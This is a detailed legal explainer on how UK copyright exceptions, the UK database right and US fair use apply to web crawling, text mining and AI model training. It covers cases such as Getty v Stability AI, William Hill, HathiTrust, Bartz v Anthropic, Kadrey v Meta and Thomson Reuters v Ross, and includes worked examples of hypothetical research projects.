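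English courts normally treat a statute as "always speaking", so they apply it to technology that Parliament could not have foreseen. Smith relied on this principle in *Getty* to extend an older part of the Act to cloud storage. She also quoted a warning from Lord Wilberforce's 1981 judgment in another case that courts should be less willing to extend an Act designed to be restrictive, and much less willing where the new subject differs "in kind or dimension". A publisher would cite this warning against anyone who relied on section 29A to train a large language model.

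Training probably counts as analysis whatever the model later produces. The exception's wording does not depend on the type of result, and other rules already deal with harmful results. The purpose must be non-commercial, and published material that reproduces a substantial part of an article infringes copyright under the ordinary rules. But a court might well look for a reason to disagree if a university chatbot competed with newspapers.

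Even on that generous reading, the exception does not cover every stage of a model's life. The CREATe researchers divide the process into collecting data, organising it, training the model and operating it. Section 29A suits the collection and training stages best, and it covers most of the organising stage, since cleaned and reformatted versions are further copies made for the same analysis.

The research exception may not cover translation. The Act treats translation as adaptation, which is legally separate from copying, and section 29A mentions only making a copy. On a strict reading, the exception does not cover a group that runs Polish news articles through translation software before analysing them, though there is no obvious reason to exclude such work.

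The exception also mostly does not cover operating a finished system. If a model outputs long passages from an article, or a search tool built on the corpus displays the article, the copying serves the system's users and not the original analysis, so the people running the system need some other justification.

### Purpose and acknowledgement

Research must be the "sole" purpose of the copy. If the Leeds group collects articles both for a study and for a product that its industrial partner plans to sell, it fails this condition from the start, even if the study is genuine. Deciding what counts as non-commercial is also difficult, particularly when a company pays for the research.

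An acknowledgement normally identifies the work by its title or another description, and names the author unless the work was published anonymously. The Act requires the acknowledgement to accompany the copy, so it belongs in the stored dataset. A crawler can meet the requirement by saving each article's address, headline and byline with the text when it downloads the page.

Readers' comments are harder to acknowledge, because one page may carry hundreds of them under invented names. The allowance for practicality should help here, and would help more with a corpus of several billion documents. Relying on it looks less convincing if the researcher's own cleaning script deleted the bylines.

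Performers' rights matter to a project that collects songs, readings or recorded drama. The *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014*, which inserted section 29A, also created a matching exception for recordings of performances. This exception has no acknowledgement rule, but the researcher must still acknowledge the copyright works in the recording. Its other conditions are nearly the same as those in section 29A.

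### Limits on what happens to the copies

A researcher who made her copies lawfully can still infringe copyright by transferring one to "any other person" or using one for a purpose the exception does not cover, unless the copyright owner has authorised it. The ban on transfer has no exception for other academics, for free sharing or for checking published results. It conflicts with normal scientific practice more than any other part of section 29A, because journals and funders often expect authors to share their data.

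It also fits poorly with the first part of the section, which lets one person copy a work so that another can analyse it. That permission seems to achieve little if the copier can never hand the copy over. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the university as the person that makes and holds the copies, so that its librarian, programmer and professor can all work on the same files. Another is for the analyst to use the copier's machine. Neither approach helps the Leeds group email its corpus to Boston, but the Boston partners could send their code to Leeds, have it run there and receive only the results.

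The ban on other uses still applies if a researcher's plans change. If a doctoral student collects articles for her thesis and later founds a company, the company cannot train its product on those copies without licences or another exception, even though her original copying remains lawful.

The consequences are worse if somebody sells or rents out a copy, or offers to, because the law then treats it as an infringing copy for the purposes of that deal. Advertising a corpus for sale counts as a deal. If the deal infringes copyright, the law treats the copy as infringing permanently, which can expose businesses that trade in it later to liability.

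Publishers cannot use a contract to forbid copying that section 29A allows, because of the contract override rule. Under the Intellectual Property Office's guidance, they can still take reasonable measures to keep their networks secure and stable, provided that these do not unreasonably restrict mining. According to the assessment, PLoS, an open access publisher that let anyone mine its whole collection, had reported no trouble with server load. The exception does not affect database right, so copying that engages that right needs its own justification.

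### Temporary copies and fair dealing

Section 28A, the exception for temporary copies, is not limited to non-commercial use, which is why AI developers cite it. The copy must be transient or incidental, and an essential part of a technological process. Its only purpose must be to pass a work through a network or to enable a lawful use of the work, and it must have no economic significance of its own. The exception does not cover computer programs or databases.

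The leading case concerns a process much like scraping. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring business, scanned newspaper articles, converted the scans to text and searched them for its clients' keywords. It then printed each keyword with the five words on either side. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that the printout was not a temporary copy, because it lasted until somebody chose to throw it away. In a second ruling in 2012, the court accepted that the earlier copies, which the process deleted, could qualify as temporary.

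There is therefore a reasonable argument that section 28A covers a program that fetches an article, counts its words in memory and discards the text within seconds. That argument fails for a saved corpus, because it stays on disk until a person deletes it. This rules out most research crawls, since researchers need to keep the text to correct errors and rerun their analysis. The batches that pass briefly through memory during training look more temporary, but they come from a stored corpus, and a rights holder could also argue that copies used to build a valuable model have independent economic significance.

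Section 29 allows fair dealing for non-commercial research. Unlike section 29A, it covers acts other than copying and does not require computational analysis. The 2014 regulations extended it from written, musical and artistic works to every type of work, including films and sound recordings, and stopped contracts from overriding it.

Section 29 is poorly suited to copying in bulk. According to the government's guidance, fair dealing covers limited extracts, copying a whole work would not generally be fair, and the researcher must consider the financial effect on the owner. A historian can rely on section 29 to copy several paragraphs into her notes, but probably could not rely on it to copy 100,000 complete articles. Nor does it allow for a shared dataset, because copying by someone other than the researcher is not fair dealing if that person knows the copying will supply much the same material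 to several people at about the same time for the same purpose.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI* and the release of models

A group that cannot share its corpus may still want to share the model it trained. Whether sharing the model transfers a copy depends on what the weights contain, and *Getty* is the only English judgment that comes close to addressing this question. It did not concern section 29A, because the copyright claim that remained at judgment was about importing and distributing infringing copies.

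Getty had dropped its claims about training and database right. It had also dropped its claim about the images that the model produced, because Stability AI had blocked the relevant prompts. Getty based its surviving claim on section 27(3) of the Act, under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs, but argued that this did not matter, because making the weights had involved copying the photographs and the same process would have been unlawful in the UK.

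Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible because the Act defines copying to include electronic storage "in any medium", and she saw no reason to protect a work on a floppy disk but not in the cloud. She drew on a 2004 case about computer games, in which a judge found that a memory chip became an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held part of a game.

That case also counted against Getty, because the chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the work, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained a copyright work. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, Smith described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She dismissed the claim.

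Her finding rests on Getty's concessions and on evidence about one family of models. The court heard that a network can learn general patterns and memorise particular items at the same time. The main cause of memorisation is probably duplication, where the same item appears many times in the training data or the developer passes the data through the network too often. Unusual items that fit no general pattern are also at risk of being memorised. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs. Taylor Wessing expects other copyright owners to argue that weights do in effect store their works, and thinks the argument could succeed where a work is distinctive and the model has over-fitted (learned its examples too closely).

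In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. In her ruling on the consequences of the trial, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a new point on which reasonable lawyers might differ. She also had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned the training claims, so that nobody could later suggest a court had decided them. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026 but does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

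If Smith's reasoning stands, releasing a model that contains no copies should not breach section 29A's ban on transferring copies. The same is not true of a model that has memorised articles, because everyone who downloads the model also receives the articles.

A win for Getty would probably not change this for a model trained in Leeds under section 29A, since training it did not infringe copyright. It could matter a great deal for models trained abroad, because many university projects start from an open model that a foreign company trained on unlicensed material. If Getty won, downloading the weights for research might count as importing an infringing copy, provided the researcher knew or had reason to believe that it was one.

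### A classifier trained on 100,000 news pages

Suppose the Leeds group wants to train a classifier that labels each article by how it portrays migrants. It collects 80,000 articles from open news sites, 15,000 through the university library's newspaper subscription and 5,000 from a website that reposts paywalled articles without permission. The project has public funding and no commercial partner.

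| What the group does | Does section 29A allow it? |
|---|---|
| Saves the 80,000 open articles | Very probably |
| Saves the 15,000 subscription articles | Yes, even if the library's licence forbids mining |
| Saves the 5,000 reposted articles | Probably not, for want of lawful access |
| Removes menus and duplicates, and converts the text | Yes, if the source details stay with each article |
| Trains and tests the classifier on the lawful copies | Almost certainly |
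| Pays freelancers abroad to label articles on their own computers | Probably not, because they receive copies |
| Publishes word counts and accuracy scores | Needs no exception, because these contain no protected text |
| Quotes a few sentences in a journal article | No, but fair dealing for quotation should cover it |
| Puts the full texts in a public repository | No |
| Gives the texts to a start-up for its own product | No |

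Labelling is the step most likely to cause an accidental breach. A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled, and the group may need several thousand of them. University staff can label articles on the group's own system, but sending articles to a freelancer, or to an AI company whose model labels them automatically, gives copies to someone else. The group could argue that a contractor working only on its instructions is part of the university's own research. The 2012 assessment mentioned analysis by "an authorised agent", but that phrase does not appear in the Act.

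Storing the corpus with a commercial cloud provider raises the same question, though less seriously. The provider holds the files but normally has no right to read or use them, so calling this a transfer seems strained. No court has ruled on the point, and a contract that let the provider train its own models on customers' data would considerably weaken the argument that no transfer has taken place.

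When the study ends, the group will want to keep the articles in case another scholar challenges its results. Section 29A sets no deadline for deletion, and checking an analysis is still part of the research. But officials assumed in 2012 that nobody would use the exception to build "an enduring archive of the originals", so keeping the files for a fixed period is easier to defend than keeping them permanently. To let other researchers repeat the work, the group can publish its code and a list of article addresses. Those researchers will have to make their own copies, and some pages will have changed or disappeared by then.

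Releasing the classifier should be safe if it is a simple model that stores one number for each word in its vocabulary, because nobody could rebuild an article from those numbers. If the classifier is instead an adapted large language model, the group should test whether it can reproduce its training articles. Memorisation is a particular risk with news because hundreds of sites often publish the same agency report almost word for word. Removing the duplicates before training reduces that risk.

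## Collections of facts: the UK database right

Much of what researchers crawl resembles a list, such as a set of job adverts, bus times or asking rents. Copyright does not protect the facts in such a list, but in the UK the firm that assembled it may own a database right, which protects the money and effort that went into the collection. The right comes from a 1996 EU directive, which the UK implemented through the *Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997*. These regulations remain in force after Brexit.

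### What the right covers

A database is a collection of independent works, data or other materials, arranged systematically and individually accessible. Its maker gets the right automatically after a substantial investment in "obtaining, verifying or presenting" the contents. The investment can be money, staff time or technical resources, and the right does not require creativity.

The right lasts for 15 years from the end of the year in which the maker completed the database. If the maker publishes the database within that period, the 15 years run from the end of the year of publication instead. A substantial new investment in changing the contents starts a fresh term, so a continually updated listings site may never lose protection.

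A person infringes the right by extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of a database's contents without the owner's consent. Extraction means transferring contents to another medium, permanently or temporarily, as a crawler does when it saves listings. Re-utilisation means making contents available to the public, as a researcher does by posting the resulting table online. The Regulations contain no counterpart to the copyright exception for temporary copies, so deleting the listings after counting them may not avoid infringement.

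CopyrightUser equates data mining with re-utilisation, which seems wrong on these definitions. A researcher who analyses listings on her own machine makes nothing available to the public. The legal problem is that she extracted the listings first.

A lawful user of a published database may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot prohibit this. But repeated and systematic extraction of small parts may amount to extraction of a substantial part. Crawling slowly protects the website's server but is not a defence to infringing database right, because a crawler that takes a different 1% of a database every night will have all of it after 100 nights.

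Since the end of 2020, new databases have qualified for the right only if at least one maker has a specified connection with the UK or the Isle of Man. A company meets this test if it is incorporated there and has either its main place of business there, or a registered office there and continuing links with the local economy. The original 1997 rules also covered makers from the European Economic Area, and their databases from before 2021 keep their UK protection until it expires. A purely American listings site has no database right in the UK, although copyright still protects the photographs on it.

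### Creating data and obtaining it

A dispute over horse racing made the investment test narrower than it looks. The British Horseracing Board, then the sport's governing body, spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, owners and forthcoming races. William Hill, a bookmaker, published the times and runners of each day's races on its betting site, taking them from newspapers and a commercial data feed rather than directly from the Board. A High Court judge found in 2001 that this infringed the Board's database right, and the Court of Appeal referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

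In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" means spending on finding and collecting existing material, not on creating new material. The Board created the list of runners by taking entries and deciding which horses would run, and its checks on those entries were part of the same process. The Court of Appeal then ruled for William Hill.

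It can be hard to tell creating data from obtaining it. In CopyrightUser's example, a league that draws up its own football fixture list creates data, while somebody who collects lists drawn up by others may be obtaining it. A goal exists as a fact before anyone records it, and in *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2013) the Court of Appeal held that people who recorded goals and other events at matches were obtaining data.

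The 300 news sites in the Leeds group's crawl therefore probably cannot count what they spend on writing their own articles towards database right. Spending on digitising and indexing a century of back issues might count, as might the cost of gathering other publishers' stories into one searchable archive.

The *William Hill* ruling also limited what counts as a substantial part. Judges measure quantity against the whole database, and quality by the investment that went into the part taken. The part's value to the person taking it is irrelevant, so it did not matter that William Hill needed the lists of runners for its betting site. Small extractions infringe only if together they would reconstruct the whole database or a substantial part of it. William Hill's daily lists would not have done that, but a crawl designed to build a complete copy would.

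The ruling is less helpful to a researcher who downloads data that someone else scraped, because the court held that a person can extract a database's contents indirectly, without visiting the original source.

The ruling predates the end of 2020, so it still binds most UK courts.

### Why section 29A does not help

Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 29A*, a copy made for non-commercial computational analysis "does not infringe copyright in the work" if it meets the section's conditions. This exception applies only to copyright claims. It covers copyright in a database whose selection or arrangement is the author's own intellectual creation, but it does not mention database right.

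Section 28 of the same Act, which introduces the copyright exceptions, limits them to claims of copyright infringement and leaves every other right over the same material intact.

A researcher could argue that the copyright exceptions also apply to database right. Under Schedule 1 to the Regulations, doing something that an Act of Parliament has "specifically authorised" does not infringe database right, unless the Act provides otherwise. Section 28 describes the copyright exceptions as "acts which may be done", which could count as authorisation. The argument looks weak because section 28 also preserves other rights, and this very likely counts as providing otherwise. The argument would also turn every copyright exception into a database right exception, making the Regulations' own research provision largely redundant. No UK court seems to have ruled on the point.

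The government has consistently read section 29A narrowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, its consultation paper of October 2021, states that the exception does not apply to database right, so all mining of protected databases "would require a licence". The claim about licences is too broad because it leaves out the freedom to take insubstantial parts and the research provision in regulation 20. The paper also records that a 2020 review of the copyright exceptions had received complaints about databases being out of scope.

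In June 2022 the government announced plans to remedy this with "a new copyright and database exception", which would let anyone with lawful access mine for any purpose, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*. The plan would have made little sense if section 29A already covered databases. At the time, Linklaters' *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and data mining* described non-commercial mining as already permitted, without separating copyright from the database right, so a reader could easily have concluded that academics had nothing to gain from the change.

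Ministers dropped the plan in February 2023 after objections from the creative industries, as Edwin Coe's *Copyright vs AI* recounts. The UK government's *Summary assessment of options*, prepared for the next consultation, again described the existing exception as covering "copyright works only". In March 2026 the government said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would meet its aims, so the exception still does not cover the database right.

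### Regulation 20

The research exception that does apply to database right, regulation 20 of the 1997 Regulations, is older and much narrower than section 29A. It allows a lawful user to extract a substantial part of a published database "for the purpose of illustration for teaching or research" if the extraction is fair dealing, the purpose is not commercial, and the user indicates the source.

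A lawful user is anyone with a right to use the database, under a licence or otherwise. Visitors to an open website probably qualify, because the Court of Justice accepted in *William Hill* that a maker who opens a database to the public cannot use the database right to stop people consulting it. This is less certain if the site's terms forbid automated collection. Section 29A makes such terms unenforceable where they would prevent the copying it allows, but regulation 20 has no equivalent rule. The site's operator could therefore argue that a person who agreed to the terms had no right to use the database in that way.

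The word "illustration" is a bigger difficulty. A narrow reading would require the extract to illustrate something, as a table of rents might in a lecture or a journal article, and would exclude a crawl that feeds a statistical analysis. A wider reading would cover any extraction for research. The wider reading fits the provision's purpose better, since few researchers need a substantial part of a database just to illustrate a point, but it makes the word "illustration" almost redundant.

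Regulation 20 may also not cover copying an entire database. It refers only to "a substantial part", whereas infringement covers "all or a substantial part" and the exceptions for public registers use that same longer phrase. A court might treat the difference as an accident of drafting, but a researcher who takes half the listings has a stronger argument that the exception applies, and that her dealing is fair, than one who takes every listing.

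Regulation 20 does not cover re-utilisation, so even a researcher who extracted her data lawfully cannot rely on it to publish a substantial part of the data, whether in a repository or as a supplement to an article. Passing the file privately to one co-author is probably not re-utilisation, because it does not make the contents available to the public. In that respect database right is less strict than section 29A, which bans transfer to anyone. However, the co-author's download is still an extraction and needs its own justification.

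Some of the other exceptions allow publication, but they cover official data. The body that keeps a register open to public inspection can authorise people to extract and publish information of general scientific or economic interest. CopyrightUser notes that in *77M v Ordnance Survey* (2019), a dispute over address data, the judge doubted that a profit motive necessarily ruled this exception out, though the decision did not depend on that point.

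### Harm to the maker's investment

A newer European ruling may offer researchers more than regulation 20 does. *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021) concerned a Latvian website that published employers' job adverts. A rival company's search engine copied and indexed adverts from several such sites and linked to the original pages. The Court of Justice held that this was extraction and re-utilisation, but that the website could prohibit it only if the rival's actions put at risk the website's chance of recouping its investment in the database through the database's normal operation. It left the Latvian court to decide whether there was such a risk.

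Lewis Silkin's *Database battle between job ad websites* (2021) concludes that proving extraction is now "only half of the battle" for an owner. An academic crawl would usually pass the test easily, because a university that stores job adverts to study wages does not take visitors or advertising from the site. The crawl could fail if the site sells its data to researchers, because a free copy would then replace a sale.

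However, the court gave judgment in June 2021, too late to bind UK courts, and a database owner could point out that the UK Regulations do not mention harm.

An older ruling on search engines, *Innoweb v Wegener* (2013), still binds most UK courts, and it favoured the database owner. But its reasoning also depended on lost income. According to Bird & Bird's *CV-Online Latvia*, the court objected that users could search a database without visiting its home page, which deprived the maker of income. A UK judge could therefore adopt the harm test as a development of the earlier cases. Until one does, the test is a good fallback argument for a researcher but not a sound basis for planning a crawl.

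### *Feist* and the United States

American law has no database right. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published a directory for a wider area. Feist used them anyway. Its directory contained 1,309 entries identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

The Supreme Court held that Feist had not infringed copyright. Names and telephone numbers are facts, which nobody authors, and listing them alphabetically is too obvious to count as original. The justices rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected compilations as a reward for hard work. A compiler can still have copyright in an original selection or arrangement, but others may copy the facts.

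Congress later considered several bills to protect databases but passed none of them. The closest remaining protection is a claim, available in some states, for misappropriating "hot news". It covers competitors who free-ride on time-sensitive information, so it would rarely apply to academic research.

### A crawl of a property-listings site

Suppose a housing researcher in Leeds wants to know whether rents rise faster near new railway stations. A British website carries 200,000 rental adverts supplied by letting agents, and each advert includes an address, an asking rent, a description and photographs. She copies every advert once a week for a year.

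The property portal very probably has a database right. Its spending on collecting adverts that agents had already written counts as investment in obtaining data, and any spending on checking the adverts or building the search page also counts. A letting agent that lists only its own properties has a weaker claim, because it created most of the data. Crawling 50 agents' sites would therefore carry less database-right risk than crawling one large portal, but it would take the researcher far more work.

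Section 29A should excuse her copies of the descriptions and photographs under copyright law, but it does not cover the site's database right, and her weekly copies extract the entire database. Regulation 20 is a doubtful defence at that scale. It would be stronger if she collected data only on the towns she is studying, left out the photographs and recorded the source. She could also argue that her crawl does not harm the site's investment, if a UK court were willing to follow *CV-Online*.

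She can publish average rents for each district, because they are her own results and not the site's contents. She should not publish the full table of addresses and rents without permission. Database right restricts her more than copyright does, since the table contains only facts.

A colleague in Boston who crawls an American listings site is in almost the opposite position. Under *Feist*, he can copy the addresses and rents, and copyright does not stop him publishing the whole table. A site that accepts every advert and sorts them by price has little original selection or arrangement to protect. He must rely on fair use to copy the descriptions and photographs, because US law has no equivalent of section 29A. Either site's operator may also try to restrict the crawl through its terms.

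Putting the Leeds table on an American server would not necessarily solve the two researchers' legal problem in the UK. In 2012, at an earlier stage of the *Football Dataco* litigation, the Court of Justice held that re-utilisation can take place in the country whose public the publisher targets, even if the server is elsewhere. A table of British rents offered to British housing researchers could therefore infringe database right in the UK.

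## Copying pages in the United States: fair use

For copies they make in Massachusetts, the Leeds group's partners in Boston depend on fair use, which judges developed in the nineteenth century and Congress wrote into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The section lists scholarship and research among its examples of purposes that can be fair, along with criticism, news reporting and teaching. A research purpose is not enough by itself, because a court must weigh four factors:

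1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the defendant used, in relation to the whole
4. the effect of the use on the work's value or potential market

No factor is decisive, and the defendant has to prove that the use was fair. A researcher therefore cannot be certain that her copying is lawful unless a court rules in her favour. But fair use has none of section 29A's fixed limits. It can cover translating a corpus, or passing it to another university, if a court finds that particular use fair. It may not be a defence to a separate claim for bypassing a technical barrier.

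### The factors applied to a crawl of news sites

Suppose the Boston partners save every article from the same 300 news sites, use software to measure how newspapers portray migrants, and publish only the results.

The first factor favours them. They work for a nonprofit university and use the articles as data, whereas the newspapers published the articles to be read. Judges call a use with a new purpose like this "transformative". A research purpose alone would not have been enough. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a scientist at an oil company had photocopied eight journal articles for his files. The Second Circuit held that this was not fair use, largely because he wanted the articles for the same reason as any subscriber. Texaco was a commercial company, but a professor who used a crawler to build a reading library would face much the same objection.

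Under the second factor, courts protect fiction and art more strongly than factual writing, and unpublished work more strongly than published work. News reports are factual and published, which helps the partners a little, but cartoons, photographs and opinion columns are more creative. This factor rarely changes the result.

Copying whole articles would normally count against the partners under the third factor. But courts accept complete copying where the purpose requires it, and software cannot measure an article's wording without the full text. Saving photographs and videos that the software never analyses would be harder to justify, so the partners should set the crawler to skip them.

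Publishing statistics about the language of newspaper articles is unlikely to cause market harm by reducing subscriptions. Publishers have a better argument about lost licence fees, since some sell access for text mining. In *Texaco*, the court counted lost fees as market harm because a clearing house already sold photocopying licences. Other courts have refused to count them where the use is transformative, reasoning that an owner could otherwise defeat any fair use defence by offering to sell a licence for the use.

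### Transformative use after *Warhol*

The Supreme Court adopted the idea of transformative use in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". A transformative use adds something new, "with a further purpose or different character", and does not merely replace the original. Over the next three decades, some lower courts came close to treating any new meaning or style as transformative.

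The Supreme Court narrowed the idea of transformative use in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could use her portrait of the musician Prince as the reference for one illustration. Warhol made 15 more pictures from the photograph without her knowledge. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to print one of them on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

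The justices held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Her photograph and Warhol's picture had substantially the same purpose, to illustrate magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation had licensed its picture commercially. The foundation therefore needed a justification for the copying beyond a new meaning or style. The decision covered only the first factor as it applied to the 2016 licence. The Court did not decide whether Warhol had infringed copyright by making the pictures.

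*Warhol* does little to weaken the fair use argument for computational analysis, because counting words in a newspaper has a different purpose from reading it. It does more to weaken the argument for a university that builds a chatbot to answer questions about the news, since people read newspapers for the same answers. The decision also means that a court will judge each use separately, so the partners' analysis could be fair even if posting the full articles online later is not.

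### Copying for search and analysis

Two decisions of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, give researchers their best support. Both arose from Google's project to scan the books in university libraries.

The defendants in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) included several universities that had pooled their scans in HathiTrust, a shared digital library of more than ten million works. Anyone could search the full text of every book. Unless the copyright owner had allowed more, results for a book still in copyright showed only the page numbers where the search term appeared and how often it appeared on each page, without any of the text.

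The court called full-text search a "quintessentially transformative use", because a list of page numbers has a different purpose from a book. The judges accepted that the universities had to copy whole books to make the search work, and that they needed several copies, on servers in two states and on backup tapes. The Authors Guild argued that the universities should have paid for licences, but the court counted only harm from people using the search tool as a substitute for the books, and found none. HathiTrust also gave people with disabilities such as blindness access to complete texts, which the judges held was fair use, though not transformative.

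*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) went further because Google was a commercial company and showed users some of the text. Google had scanned more than 20 million books. A search returned up to three "snippets", each about an eighth of a page. The company permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, and it showed no snippets from dictionaries or cookbooks, where a few lines may be all the reader wants. After weeks of searching, researchers working for the authors had recovered no more than 16% of any book, in scattered pieces.

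Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article introduced the term "transformative" use, wrote that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". He found for Google because the search tool gave people information about books without giving them a useful substitute for the books. He also described the project's benefits for text mining, including a tool that charts how often a word appears in print over the centuries. The court held that Google also did not infringe copyright by giving each library digital copies of the books that library had supplied, because the libraries had agreed to use the copies lawfully. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

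Two other New York cases, with facts closer to a news crawl, show the limits of fair use. Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, crawled news sites and sent paying clients the headline, the opening lines and an extract around each keyword. In 2013 a district judge held that this was not fair use, because clients read the extracts in place of the articles and rarely clicked through. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let subscribers search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In 2018 the Second Circuit held that offering the clips was not fair use. The court accepted that helping people find clips was at least somewhat transformative, but TVEyes was supplying footage that Fox News could have licensed.

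The Boston partners' private corpus and published statistics are safe under these rulings. If they also built a public website that displayed the paragraph around every search term, their legal position would be similar to Meltwater's, though they would not have its commercial motive.

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Unlike a search index, which points readers towards a book, a language model can write new text that competes with the book. Two days apart in June 2025, two judges in the same federal district court in San Francisco ruled on whether training such models on books was fair use. On that question, each judge ruled for the company being sued, but for different reasons.

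In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic over the books used to develop its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and bought millions of printed books, which it cut from their bindings, scanned and threw away. It kept all the files in a permanent central library and chose sets of books from it for training. The writers did not allege that Claude had given users any infringing text.

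Judge William Alsup treated these as separate uses. He held that training was fair and "exceedingly transformative", comparing the model to a reader who studies books to write something different. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because it only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But keeping pirated books in a general library was not fair, even though the company had used some of them for training.

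Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, rather than go to trial over the pirated library. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

*Kadrey v. Meta* concerned 13 authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he thought market harm mattered more. He considered three kinds of harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but testers could not get it to produce more than 50 words of any of them. The second was the loss of fees for training licences, which he, like Alsup, refused to count. The third was market dilution, in which a model produces so many cheap competing works, such as romance novels, that people buy fewer of the originals, even though its output copies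 none of them.

Alsup had rejected the dilution argument, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria called this analogy inapt because a child cannot write countless books as quickly as a model can. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many future cases, and suggested that news might be especially vulnerable to a model that could report current events accurately. But Meta won because the plaintiffs had hardly raised the argument and had offered no useful evidence for it.

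Their disagreement matters to universities that train generative models. On Alsup's view, an academic model that writes news summaries harms nobody's market unless it reproduces articles. A publisher could win on Chhabria's view by proving that the summaries reduce its readership, whatever the university's motives. A model that only labels articles would be safe on either view because it writes nothing that competes with them.

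### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence in the first appeal decision on AI training. ROSS's system was a comparatively simple search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are free of copyright. According to the court's opinion, contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for the system (Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, 2026). Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

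To save time, the contractors based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write for each point of law in an opinion. The "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely declined to decide the case without a trial. He changed his mind in Bibas (2025), *Memorandum Opinion*, and held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

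The appeal judges agreed. ROSS pointed out that it had used the headnotes only to train its system, so its customers never saw them. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court accepted this was arguably a slight difference in use, but looked at what the training was for. Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, so the judges considered ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best".

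The court distinguished *Authors Guild v. Google* because Google's search tool could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. ROSS could also have written its questions from the ten million free opinions it already had. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court held, as quoted by Brinsa. The second factor slightly favoured ROSS because headnotes are largely factual. ROSS had used only a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but because it had not needed any of them, the third factor did not favour it. The fourth went against ROSS because its product competed directly with Westlaw.

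In a footnote, the court also considered how ROSS had tried to get into Westlaw. One employee had posed as a lawyer working alone, and another had used a student account while hiding his employer. The court thought this counted against ROSS to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A publisher would probably make the same argument against an academic who lied to get an account.

Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Because ROSS's system created no new expression, she and her colleagues did not have to decide whether training a model that writes new text is transformative, or whether market dilution counts as harm. They also left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly can be copyrighted at all.

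People on both sides expect the reasoning to spread anyway. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, an industry group, makes the rights holders' case. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), from a group that favours wide access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The narrower reading seems better supported by the facts, since few defendants will have told customers so openly that they meant to replace the copyright owner.

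The same court had ruled more generously five months earlier. UpCodes, an online platform, had republished technical standards that building codes incorporate by reference. The law firm Sterne Kessler explains that the court found this likely to be fair use, despite word-for-word copying, because the platform was telling people what the law is and the standards body had not proved lost sales. Together, the two rulings suggest that in the Third Circuit the purpose of the copying and the evidence of market harm matter more than the amount copied.

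No later appeal ruling on AI training seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Williams described the question as unsettled in November.

### Pirated sources and infringing uploads

Alsup and Chhabria also disagreed about pirated copies. Alsup doubted that anybody could justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it, even if they used it at once for a fair purpose and then deleted it. Chhabria thought a court should judge the download by its ultimate purpose, which in Meta's case was transformative training. He considered the source relevant mainly if the downloading had helped the pirate libraries, for instance by bringing them income. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them.

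On Alsup's view, anyone who knowingly uses a collection like Books3 takes a serious legal risk. It is less clear how his view applies to an ordinary crawler, which picks up reposted articles and other pirated material by accident.

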